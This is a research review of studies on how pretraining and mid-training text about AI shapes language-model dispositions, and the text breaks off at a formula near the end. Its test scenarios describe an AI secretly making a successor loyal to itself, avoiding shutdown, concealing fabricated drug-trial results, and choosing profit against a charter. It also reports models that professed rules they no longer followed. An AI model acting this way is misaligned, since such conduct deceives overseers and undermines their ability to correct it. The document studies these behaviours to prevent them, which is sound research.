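*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models learn some of their behavior from what people write about AI. If most stories and essays about AI describe systems that scheme, a model prompted to act as an AI assistant may predict that the assistant will scheme.

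The baseline started from the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter *Deep Ignorance* model, taken before its final phase. The team then gave it a new mid-training stage of 50 billion tokens, with longer documents, better web text and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. The learning rate rose again to three-quarters of its original peak and then fell to zero.

To measure dispositions, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misaligned action, which a developer would not want, always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. Choosing at random would give a misalignment rate of 50 per cent.

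Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and explains why, and a similar number in which it takes the misaligned action. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook. The team generated no documents for them, so the results on these scenarios show whether the effect carries over to new questions.

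The team added these documents at different times in three groups of models. In the first group, the documents made up about 1 per cent of the text throughout training, or 5.5 billion tokens. The second group trained on 500 million tokens of them, spread through mid-training only, the last 9 per cent of the run. The third group trained on the same 500 million tokens after mid-training, mixed half and half with repeated mid-training text, and this extra billion tokens made up the final 1 per cent or less of the run.

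All the models then went through the same post-training on about 2 million conversations and 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before and after post-training. "Held-out" refers to the textbook scenarios.

| Change to the training text | Base model | Base model, held-out | Assistant | Assistant, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
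| Text about AI removed throughout | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned AI added in the final 1% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned AI added in the final 1% | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

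In the base models, text had a stronger effect in both directions when it was added late than when it was included throughout, even though the models that received it throughout had trained on eleven times as much of it. The final 1 per cent of training was about 240 steps. With a weight decay of 0.1, the running average from the earlier discussion of AdamW would give those steps about 0.3 per cent of the finished weights. They still cut the misalignment rate from 45 per cent to 1 per cent, so a stage's share of the average is a very poor predictor of its effect on a disposition.

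Post-training removed the advantage of adding text late. The assistant whose training included the positive documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for the one that received them last. That gap is within the variation between prompt wordings. When the prompt also told the assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9.3 and 9.4 per cent.

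The mid-training version did clearly worse, at 24.2 per cent, although it used the same 500 million tokens as the version that used them at the end of training. Its documents were mixed with much more other text, and its learning rate was not restarted a second time. Both differences could explain part of the gap, and so could chance, because the team trained each model only once.

Inserting positive documents late also lowered MMLU scores from 53 to 47 per cent in both assistants trained that way, while inserting them throughout lowered the score to 51 per cent.

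The results for the negative documents are harder to explain. Compared with the assistant with no added documents, the finished assistant chose the misaligned action less often when the negative documents appeared throughout training, but more often when they appeared only late. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) offers some independent support, reporting that a model with a billion parameters got better at recognising toxic language as toxic text was added to its pretraining.

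### Removing text about AI instead

Tice and colleagues also trained a model on text from which they had removed most discussion of AI. Their blocklist flagged any document that named an AI laboratory, a safety organisation or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or used one of about 150 technical terms. It also flagged documents that mentioned a robot or other intelligent machine together with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The team replaced the flagged text, which made up 9.3 per cent of the main stage and 7.9 per cent of mid-training, with repeats of the remaining text.

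Filtering data throughout pretraining lowered the base model's misalignment rate from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding positive documents throughout lowered it to 9 per cent. After post-training, the filtered assistant was only 4 points better than the unfiltered one, but the assistant trained with positive documents was 22 points better.

A filter this broad also removes neutral and favourable descriptions of AI. For example, it caught a news report about a university discussion of military ethics. The filtered model may have learned little about how an AI assistant is supposed to behave. On a separate personality test, its answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as psychopathy. The positive documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, which gives the model an example to follow in the same situations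 the test covers.

In an appendix, the team combined filtering with the positive documents. These are the misalignment rates, in per cent, on the scenarios based on essays, blog posts and podcasts:

| Positive documents added | Base model, unfiltered | Base model, filtered | Assistant, unfiltered | Assistant, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 30.8 |
| Throughout | 9.2 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
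| In mid-training | 6.0 | 2.3 | 24.2 | 20.4 |
| In the final 1% | 0.9 | 2.8 | 15.2 | 11.9 |

Once the positive documents were in the mixture, filtering changed the results by at most 5 points and sometimes made them worse. The team concludes that the small gains don't justify the complexity of filtering or the loss of useful text. That seems right for this test, but their blocklist was crude, and a filter that removed only hostile portrayals of AI might do better.

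### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about timing in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and the use of power. Another language model then applied these articles to web documents, writing first-person reflections that averaged 53 tokens.

The team inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a special marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies. They wanted to build a character with consistent values during pretraining, then attach the assistant to that character in post-training. About a tenth of the documents received a reflection, including all those that a classifier had rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text.

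The team trained five versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and five versions of one with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens:

- a baseline with no reflections
- a filtered version, which never learned to predict the harmful documents
- an early version, with reflections throughout pretraining
- a late version, with reflections only in the final phase, while the learning rate fell to zero
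- a version with reflections both throughout and again in the final phase

The early and late versions trained on the same reflections, about 2.7 billion tokens at the larger size. To keep the comparison fair, the late version first trained on the documents in the usual way. In the final phase, those documents appeared again only as context for the reflections and didn't count towards the loss. All five versions were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the reflections.

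For the larger model, early placement did better on two tests of values. One test has 678 scenarios, each with four possible actions, only one of which fits the constitution. The model with early placement chose that action 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the baseline, while late placement made little difference.

The other test consists of dilemmas about AI conduct not targeted in training. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking the drug. The early version chose a risky action about 18 points less often than the baseline, while the late version did no better than the baseline. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the baseline ranked learning and creativity highest.

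Placing the reflections late was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The late version resisted them at least as well as the early one, and every version with reflections did better than the two without. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals the model learns in post-training.

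The filtered version is the closest to ordinary data filtering, and it achieved little. At the larger size, its ranking of values resembled the baseline's, and it did no better on the dilemmas. At the smaller size, it scored 30 per cent on the constitution test, where guessing would score 25. The baseline scored 26, late placement 28 and early placement 37. The classifier was also imprecise. A stronger model checked 975 documents from the most severe category and classed 61 per cent as harmless. The check didn't measure how much harmful text the classifier had missed, so a better filter might have had more effect.

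### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two papers' results differ less after post-training. By then, in *Alignment Pretraining* too, the assistant given positive documents throughout did at least as well as those given them late. It remains unclear why late text worked so well in that paper but hardly affected values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

The similarity between the training documents and the test probably explains much of the result. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents from each of the main test questions. A model trained on them could learn, almost as a fact, that an AI in such a situation takes the aligned action. Memorising individual scenarios can't explain everything, because the late documents worked just as well on the held-out questions. But those questions had the same author and format as the main ones, and many of the same themes.

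The team's trials with fiction support this explanation. They used two sets of stories in mid-training, one of which rewrote classic novels to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. Both sets did much worse than the documents based on the test scenarios, even though the rewritten novels came to 880 million tokens. However, the stories also spent many of their tokens on plot and scenery, and their situations were less serious, so closeness to the test scenarios was not the only difference between them and the other documents.

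In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the model had further to generalise. It trained on reflections about ordinary web pages and was tested on what an AI should do in a dilemma. Late placement worked best on jailbreaks, where a harmful request resembles the harmful documents that many of the reflections discuss. This explanation fits the constitution test less well, because late placement helped little there even though the test covers the same values as the reflections. However, the test's format was quite different, and none of its scenarios appeared in the reflections.

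Too little text can't explain why late placement failed. The late version of the larger model trained on 2.7 billion tokens of reflections, over five times the 500 million that *Alignment Pretraining* used late in training on a model more than twice the size. Most of the change in that study came early in mid-training, so even 500 million tokens may have been more than its model needed.

The late reflections also got enough training time. Because the team put only one annotated document in each training sequence, the late phase took 72,895 steps, compared with about 25,000 for the normal final phase. By the same running-average arithmetic, the late phase contributes about half of the finished weights, compared with a little over a fifth for the normal phase. The long phase may have done some damage, since the versions that went through it showed a small drop in general ability. But the version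 with reflections at both times also went through it and kept its advantage on values.

Models also learn different things from the two kinds of document. Those in *Alignment Pretraining* describe what AI systems do, usually in the third person, while the reflections show a character exercising its judgement on many subjects. Minder and colleagues found that, in the smaller model, third-person reflections did little to improve constitution following even when they appeared from the start. It seems plausible that a model can learn late what people expect an AI to do, but needs much more varied text to learn to exercise judgement. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by comparing early and late placement of both kinds of document in the same model's training.

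Post-training had opposite effects in the two studies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the differences were largest in the base models and shrank afterwards. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the base models scored nearly the same. Just before fine-tuning, the early version scored 52.1 per cent on the constitution test and the baseline 49.3, a gap that could be chance. On the dilemmas, fine-tuning widened the gap from about 3 points to 18.

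That larger gap on the dilemmas depended on the fine-tuning answers sharing the reflections' voice. When the team used the original answers from public datasets, the early version lost that advantage. Tice and colleagues used ordinary post-training data, so early reflections might not have helped much on dilemmas in their setting either. Constitution following depended much less on matching answers, so early placement should still have helped with that.

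Model size seems at first to make the conflict worse. On the dilemmas, the advantage of early over late placement grew from about 4 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 in the larger one. On the hardest third of the constitution test, it grew from 7 to 14. If size caused this increase, early placement should have mattered even more at 6.9 billion parameters.

But the larger model also trained on more tokens per parameter, about 167 compared with 59 for the smaller one. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* trained on about 80, much closer to the smaller model. Late text may become less effective as a model trains on more tokens per parameter, though one run at each of two sizes isn't enough to establish that. If so, adding values late would work less well in commercial models, which train on far more tokens per parameter.

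The tests also cover different behaviour. Many scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* test whether an AI would resist being changed or shut down. On the dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the baseline did best in only one category, resistance to correction, so early reflections gave no advantage there. Neither team tried the other's questions, and both used multiple-choice tests, which may not predict what a model would do when acting on its own.

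Together, the results suggest that late text can change specific expectations about how an AI behaves and can strengthen refusals, but changes broader values less reliably. Even the narrower effects may depend on the training that follows. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on how well such effects hold up under different kinds of post-training.

### Late insertion is not late removal

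Neither study trained a model on unfiltered text for most of the run and on filtered text only at the end. Tice and colleagues applied their blocklist to both the main stage and mid-training or to neither, including in their appendix models. Minder and colleagues masked harmful documents throughout or not at all. Their late version brought the harmful documents back as context for the reflections, which is the opposite of filtering. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, but their models began with safe text and received rewritten harmful material later, the reverse of late filtering.

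No published experiment appears to have tested whether removing text about AI, or text that conflicts with a developer's values, from only the final phase changes how a model behaves. As with knowledge, removing a document at that stage doesn't change the expectations the model has already learned, though the replacement text might.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the blocklist removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the main stage and 3.4 billion from mid-training. A filter on mid-training alone would therefore catch only about 7 per cent of the flagged text, although that stage was 9 per cent of the run. Text about AI was slightly rarer in mid-training than in the web text before it. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, curation had concentrated technical biology in the final phase, so a late filter had more to remove.

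Filtering the whole run lowered the misalignment rate by 14 points in the base model and by 4 points after post-training. If a filter's effect were proportional to the number of tokens it removed, filtering only mid-training would lower the rate by about 1 point in the base model and by 0.3 points after post-training.

This estimate could be too low, because late text had an unusually large effect in the base models. Adding 500 million tokens about misaligned AI during mid-training raised the rate by 22 points. Hostile text already in the mid-training mixture might also do more harm than it would earlier, and a late filter would prevent that harm. But the added documents described the same choices that the test measured, whereas much of the text the blocklist caught only discussed machine learning or mentioned a machine near a negative word. Removing that text should therefore have a much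 weaker effect. The whole-run result supports this, since removing nearly 50 billion tokens of such text changed the base model's choices less than adding 500 million tokens of targeted documents did.

Older experiments on toxic language come closer to late removal. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) reports that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic language unprompted, but they could still do so when a prompt led them towards it. The models had evidently kept the ability and used it less by default. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) describes removing toxic text in the last stage of training as one of the most promising approaches in that earlier work, and raises the question of whether filtering every stage would work better than relying on a model to forget.

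Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared early and late starts for five methods for reducing offensive language, personal information and badly formatted code. One method discarded the worst documents. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, applying each method either from the beginning or after 50 or 90 per cent of ordinary pretraining, with the learning rate restarted. The runs that discarded documents only after 90 per cent are true final-phase filtering, though on a very small scale.

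The best method overall was to label each sentence as good or bad during training and then ask the finished model for good text. None of the five late methods matched labelling from the start on offensive language or personal information, so late filtering must have fallen short. For personal information, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 when labelling began halfway through training and 0.0023 when it began at 90 per cent.

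Those numbers compare late training with a different and better method, so they don't isolate the effect of starting a filter late. Two other findings suggest that the delay itself matters. When Korbak and colleagues filtered from the beginning, the rate of unwanted text was still falling at the end of the run, so a shorter period of filtering would probably have achieved less. They also found that starting early tended to help more with the methods that worked better, and whole-run filtering was always one of the two best methods for reducing unwanted text.

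Offensive language may be a favourable case for late removal, because ordinary polite text constantly trains a model to write differently. Most web pages don't train it in how an AI should behave when someone wants to shut it down. If a late filter removes the stories about hostile AIs and the final mixture has nothing else on the subject, little in that phase would change what the model learned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues doubted that filtering suits dispositions even when it covers the whole run, partly because other researchers had found that harmful training data sometimes made models safer.

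## Do the effects survive later training?

Filtering a topic out of all of pretraining leaves a model ignorant of it even after a good deal of later training. Filtering only the final phase probably can't do the same, although nobody has measured this. Dispositions can be much more fragile than gaps in knowledge. In one experiment, fine-tuning on 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of earlier text about how a model should behave.

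Almost every model the public uses has gone through post-training. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, to adapt it to a task or to restore what the developer left out.

### How long whole-run filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on scientific text about the topic they had removed. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much retraining as models with post-training safeguards withstood. Other researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

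The main safeguard in this comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations but ordinary text doesn't. In a separate test, the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on proxy knowledge didn't change. This is probably because circuit breaking only hides knowledge, so any further training may uncover it, whereas a filtered model has little of that knowledge to uncover.

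Resistance to 300 million tokens of later training is still limited, since that is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text is harder to obtain than computing power. The research dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and the dataset covers only fairly harmless proxy material. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. Circuit breaking did help with that, so the team recommends combining the two.

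In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford also describe filtering throughout pretraining as robust, and contrast it with safeguards added after training. They found that developers can still align a filtered model on the topic it knows little about, so filtering need not interfere with later safety training.

### Would a final-phase filter last as long?

None of these tests included a model filtered only in the final phase, so any answer is an inference. The amounts of text suggest that such a model would relearn the filtered material quickly. By the earlier estimate, the blocklist flagged about 42 billion tokens in the main stage of *Deep Ignorance*. A model filtered only in the final phase would have trained on all of them, about 140 times as much text as the retraining test used. The documents caught by the narrowest filter would alone be about 16 times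 as much. The retraining text was more concentrated, but the model would still start with most of the knowledge that retraining is meant to supply.

A model that appears to have forgotten something can also relearn it quickly, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the English-only model, on both Korean and English text, until the two were almost indistinguishable.

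When the team retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated. The same thing happened in arithmetic when the removed skills were multiplication and division. A model can therefore behave as if it had never learned a skill while its weights still hold most of what it needs to recover that skill.

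This is the closest measured evidence on final-phase filtering, and it is discouraging. Lee and colleagues trained the model to behave as if it knew no Korean. A late filter only withholds text, so a model trained with one would probably still show more of its knowledge than theirs did, and relearn at least as quickly. But their models were tiny, and Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training text, a far larger share than virology has in any web corpus. A long final phase might also remove more of the hidden knowledge than the imitation training did.

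Lee and colleagues also tested how much of a model has to change before the loss becomes durable. They suppressed the unwanted skill, shrank all the weights and added random noise, then trained the damaged model to imitate its suppressed version. With α as the amount of damage, β as the scale of the noise and *N* as the noise itself, the damaged weights are

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ*N*.

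The experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. Weight decay in the final phase of *Deep Ignorance* shrinks the older weights by about 16 per cent, which is near the bottom of the range tested for α. The comparison is loose, because ordinary training doesn't suppress the skill first. But it fits the idea that a short final phase changes too little of the model to make a loss of knowledge last.

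There are two exceptions. The first is facts that appear only in the final phase's text, which a late filter should keep out as durably as a filter on the whole run. The second is methods that train against the knowledge directly, such as the gradient ascent in *DETER*.

### Safe text first, harmful subjects later

For dispositions, Sam and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of timing followed by further training. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and varied when a set of safety measures began. The measures replaced harmful web pages with three kinds of text:

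- rewritten versions that kept the useful facts and explained why the behaviour was dangerous
- conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request
- passages with a special tag scattered through them to mark them as potentially unsafe

One model trained on this material from the start, a second started on it after 20 per cent of the run, a third after 60 per cent, and a fourth never received it. Before receiving it, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated as safe, so the fourth model trained on filtered text for its whole run, with nothing replacing the harmful text.

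The team tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, and after a further round of fine-tuning on school maths problems. They also generated answers in two ways. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam, a safety-aware method, keeps several possible answers going at once and drops the half most likely to lead to the "unsafe" tag. The safest starting points were as follows:

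| Model | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20 or 60% | from the start |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60% | from the start |
| After fine-tuning on maths | about 20% | from the start |

SafeBeam relies on the tag, so it makes sense that more training with the tag helps. The results for ordinary decoding are less clear. For models tested after the maths fine-tuning, Sam and colleagues give the best starting point as 20 to 60 per cent of the way through pretraining in one place, roughly 20 per cent in another, and 0 or 20 per cent in a third. If the last two are right, the measures that began at 60 per cent worked well at first but held up less well under later training.

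Starting later also meant that a model received less safety material. The model that started 60 per cent of the way through training received it for only two-fifths as long as the model that had it throughout. The team points out that more material didn't consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But the same pattern could arise if a model benefits both from more safety material and from a period of ordinary training first. The best start would then fall somewhere in the middle, and the experiment can't show how much each effect contributes.

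More importantly, starting with safe text is the reverse of final-phase filtering, which puts safe text last. The benefit of a late start here is therefore not evidence that filtering can start late.

The fourth model trained only on safe text, yet straight after pretraining it was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding. None of the four trained on the original harmful pages, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering was worse than not filtering.

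O'Brien and colleagues made that comparison with two models of the same size from an earlier project, *Safety Pretraining*. One was trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and the other on unfiltered text. After instruction tuning, the filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak. A model trained without any text about harmful requests may be worse at recognising them. Withholding such text only at the end would avoid that problem, but the model would keep whatever it had already learned from the harmful pages.

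### When later training contradicts earlier text

Several teams have trained finished base models on additional text before post-training and tested what happened to the models' dispositions. This differs from changing the last part of the original pretraining run, but the experiments still show how well a disposition acquired late survives later training.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues, is the largest of these studies, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. Its experiments are set in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, under which crews are chosen by skill, workload and whose turn it is, or choose the cheapest crew. The invented setting makes it less likely that earlier training had already biased the models for or against the charter.

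The 110-billion-parameter model was first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. It then went through general instruction tuning, followed by training on 8,192 examples of the task itself. In all of these examples, the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest, so they didn't reveal which motive was behind the choice. In tests where the charter and the lowest price conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time.

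The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the clerk chose the cheapest crew against the charter. Charter-following fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The same change in the other direction cut the profit-seeking model's rate from 92 to 46 per cent. The paper puts the contrary examples at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, but by either count the earlier documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens.

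The result is less surprising than the 2 per cent figure makes it look, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives equally well. Every example that distinguished between the motives favoured profit, and a model that learns from evidence should weight those examples heavily. However, both motives also weakened when a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit, so one-sided evidence can't be the whole explanation.

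The models retained their knowledge of the charter. In conversation, the model that now mostly chose the cheapest crew could still describe the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before, though it had mostly stopped acting on them. A developer who only asked such a model about its values would have missed the change.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples, also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. When the model could reason before answering, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

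### Rules that later training never demonstrates

Developers can't cover every situation in post-training, so they hope earlier documents will cover the rest. To test this, Baines and colleagues used fine-tuning examples that always followed the charter but relied on only five of its seven rules. The model had read about the other two only in the earlier documents.

In the largest model, adherence to those two rules rose from 19 per cent without the charter documents to 53 per cent with them. In a 27-billion-parameter model, it rose from 26 to 37 per cent. Every model fully followed the five demonstrated rules, whether or not it was trained on the documents.

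Many of the documents contained worked examples of clerks applying the rules. When the team replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank. The paper reports that they fell "by a factor of" 0.73 in the larger model and 0.35 in the smaller one, which could mean that the larger model lost either about a quarter or about three-quarters of its gain. On either reading, part of the benefit came from seeing the rule applied.

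A second setting used an invented version of Python with eight unusual rules. The fine-tuning examples demonstrated only four of them. As fine-tuning went on, models of every size followed the other four less often. They may have learned from the examples that those rules didn't apply.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition. The clerk's task is also much simpler than the situations in which developers worry about a model's motives.

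### When later training leaves the subject out

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, got a much more encouraging result. They took finished base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained them on about 200 million tokens built from 185,000 prompts. About a quarter of the prompts were unsafe, and the rest were ordinary questions.

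For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document covering the user's goal, the relevant facts, the possible consequences of answering and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer, and a larger model discarded poor attempts. The steps were the same for maths problems and for harmful requests, such as one for help stealing passwords. The team hoped that tying safety to general reasoning would make safety harder to lose.

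Before any post-training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model complied with 34.1 per cent of harmful requests. The extra training cut this to 6.6 per cent and raised the model's average on general tests from 47.6 to 73.1. The team then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples, using either an even mix of safety and general questions or general questions alone. They did the same with models that had trained on text from *Safety Pretraining* or *Alignment Pretraining*. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first after the mixed fine-tuning and then after the general-only version:

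| Extra text before fine-tuning | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2, 26.3 | 10.8, 13.6 | 12.6, 11.6 |
| *Safety Pretraining* | 12.4, 37.1 | 7.7, 17.3 | 5.0, 15.9 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 12.3, 28.0 | 7.3, 14.5 | 4.6, 18.0 |
| *Safety Mid-Training* | 8.9, 11.2 | 5.5, 7.6 | 3.4, 5.1 |

All three kinds of text helped when fine-tuning included safety examples. Without those examples, only the models trained by Zhao and colleagues' method kept most of their advantage. Models trained on the other two kinds of text were no safer than models given no extra text. This is a hard test for the documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, which describe how an AI should behave, because few of them are likely to cover a user's request for help with a crime.

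The advantage also survived reinforcement learning. Leaving safety prompts and safety rewards out of that stage made the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model 13.2 points less safe, compared with 1.4 points for the model with the extra training.

Two details limit how far the result generalizes. First, the fine-tuning answers followed the same reasoning steps as the earlier text, even for general questions, so the later training partly repeated what the model had already learned. This repetition can't explain the whole result, because the models trained on the two alternative kinds of text were also fine-tuned on answers in this format. Second, the extra training included refusals written as conversations, the format the tests use, so it directly demonstrated the tested behaviour.

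A second test of later training on unrelated material had a more mixed result. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples. The documents influenced which values a model learned from the same examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) further fine-tuned two of the resulting 32-billion-parameter models on harmless, unrelated questions.

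Both models had become less likely to take harmful, self-interested actions in test scenarios. At the worst point of further, unrelated training, the model that had learned only from examples had lost 88 per cent of that improvement, compared with 39 per cent for the model that had first trained on the documents. Training on the documents first therefore made the improvement more durable, though the team ran each test only once.

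They also found that the timing of unrelated training matters. Mixing ordinary questions with the examples from the start preserved both the behaviour and the model's general ability. Adding the same kind of questions afterwards restored the ability but weakened the behaviour.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test closer to commercial practice. OpenAI trained two copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents, one on the positive set and the other on the negative set. It then gave both copies, and a third trained on neither set, its usual kind of training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

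The three models still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, though by less than Tice and colleagues had found. On most chat tests, the positive and negative documents had similar effects, and the models trained on them did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On agentic tests, the three models had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that any text about misalignment, positive or negative, may make the subject more prominent to the model. The documents may also never have influenced behaviour in realistic tasks, in which case the later training had little to erase.

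### Which result should developers expect?

The charter experiments and *Safety Mid-Training* are compatible because their later training differed. After the extra training, Zhao and colleagues never gave their models an example of complying with a harmful request, whereas Baines and colleagues gave theirs contrary examples, and a small number was enough to counteract the earlier training. Refusals that a model has practised directly can survive later training on other subjects, but nobody has shown that they would survive training that rewards complying with harmful requests. Minder and colleagues found that late reflections improved resistance to jailbreaks, which also suggests that refusals are among the easier dispositions to instil late.

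For large commercial models, the charter experiments seem the better guide. Post-training for these models covers a huge range of tasks, and some will probably reward cutting corners. The charter experiments also used much larger models, which had to infer a motive instead of repeating a practised response. *Safety Mid-Training* is more relevant to someone fine-tuning a small open model on ordinary questions, where contrary examples should be rare.

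Both results are discouraging for using a filter in the final phase to change a model's dispositions. All of these teams added text, and the most durable effects came from text that demonstrated the desired behaviour, whereas a filter only removes text. Even when Tice and colleagues removed text about AI from the whole run, most of the improvement disappeared after post-training, and a filter applied only in the final phase would start with a smaller improvement.

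In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, unrelated training pulled the models back towards their original behaviour. If the same happens after pretraining, a model would tend to return to the habits it learned over most of the run, before the final-phase filter began. A developer worried about dispositions might do better to look for contrary examples in the post-training data. But de la Fuente and Conmy cite other work in which filtering fine-tuning data often failed to remove bad behaviour.

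## What would a fair test look like, and what would it cost?

A fair test of final-phase filtering could need as few as two more training runs of about 1,420 GPU-hours each, because most of the pieces are already public. The design crosses two choices: whether to filter the main stage of pretraining, and whether to filter the final phase. That gives four models, two of which exist:

| Main stage | Final phase | Status |
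|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | Published |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | Missing |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | Missing |
| Filtered | Filtered | Published |

A run that filters only the final phase would show whether curating that phase alone works as data filtering. A run that filters every phase except the last would measure what the curated mixture teaches on its own.

The model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists 18 models whose pretraining differed only in the data. They include checkpoints from the end of the main stage, one unfiltered and one for each of three filter strengths. O'Brien and colleagues also published the training mixtures and the filtering code. Another team could therefore train the unfiltered checkpoint on a filtered final mixture, and a filtered checkpoint on the unfiltered final mixture.

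The optimiser's running averages of recent gradients may still be missing, since EleutherAI describes their upload as in progress. Starting without them probably does little harm, because they span only 10 to 20 steps and a warmup of 1 per cent would give them about 120 steps to recover. A cautious team would still repeat the two published combinations, so that all four models start the final phase in the same way.

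### The price of the missing runs

O'Brien and colleagues put a full training run at about 15,632 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The final phase uses 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so it should take an eleventh of that, or about 1,420 GPU-hours. The two missing models together would take 2,840 GPU-hours, and each run would last about 11 hours on the team's 128 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the pair would cost about $8,500. The contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000.

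Training both models from scratch would take over 31,000 hours. Starting from the published checkpoints is what makes the test cheap.

In a larger experiment, a team could use the same checkpoints to switch the filter on earlier, since EleutherAI saved 101 of them for each main-stage model. Starting halfway through the main stage would take about 8,500 hours per run. A few such runs would show whether the steep decline that Rathi and Radford found in much smaller models also occurs at 6.9 billion parameters.

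### The recovered fraction

The natural summary of the result is the share of the whole-run filter's effect that the late filter achieves. Write *S*(main, final) for a model's score on the target topic, with U for unfiltered and F for filtered. The recovered fraction is

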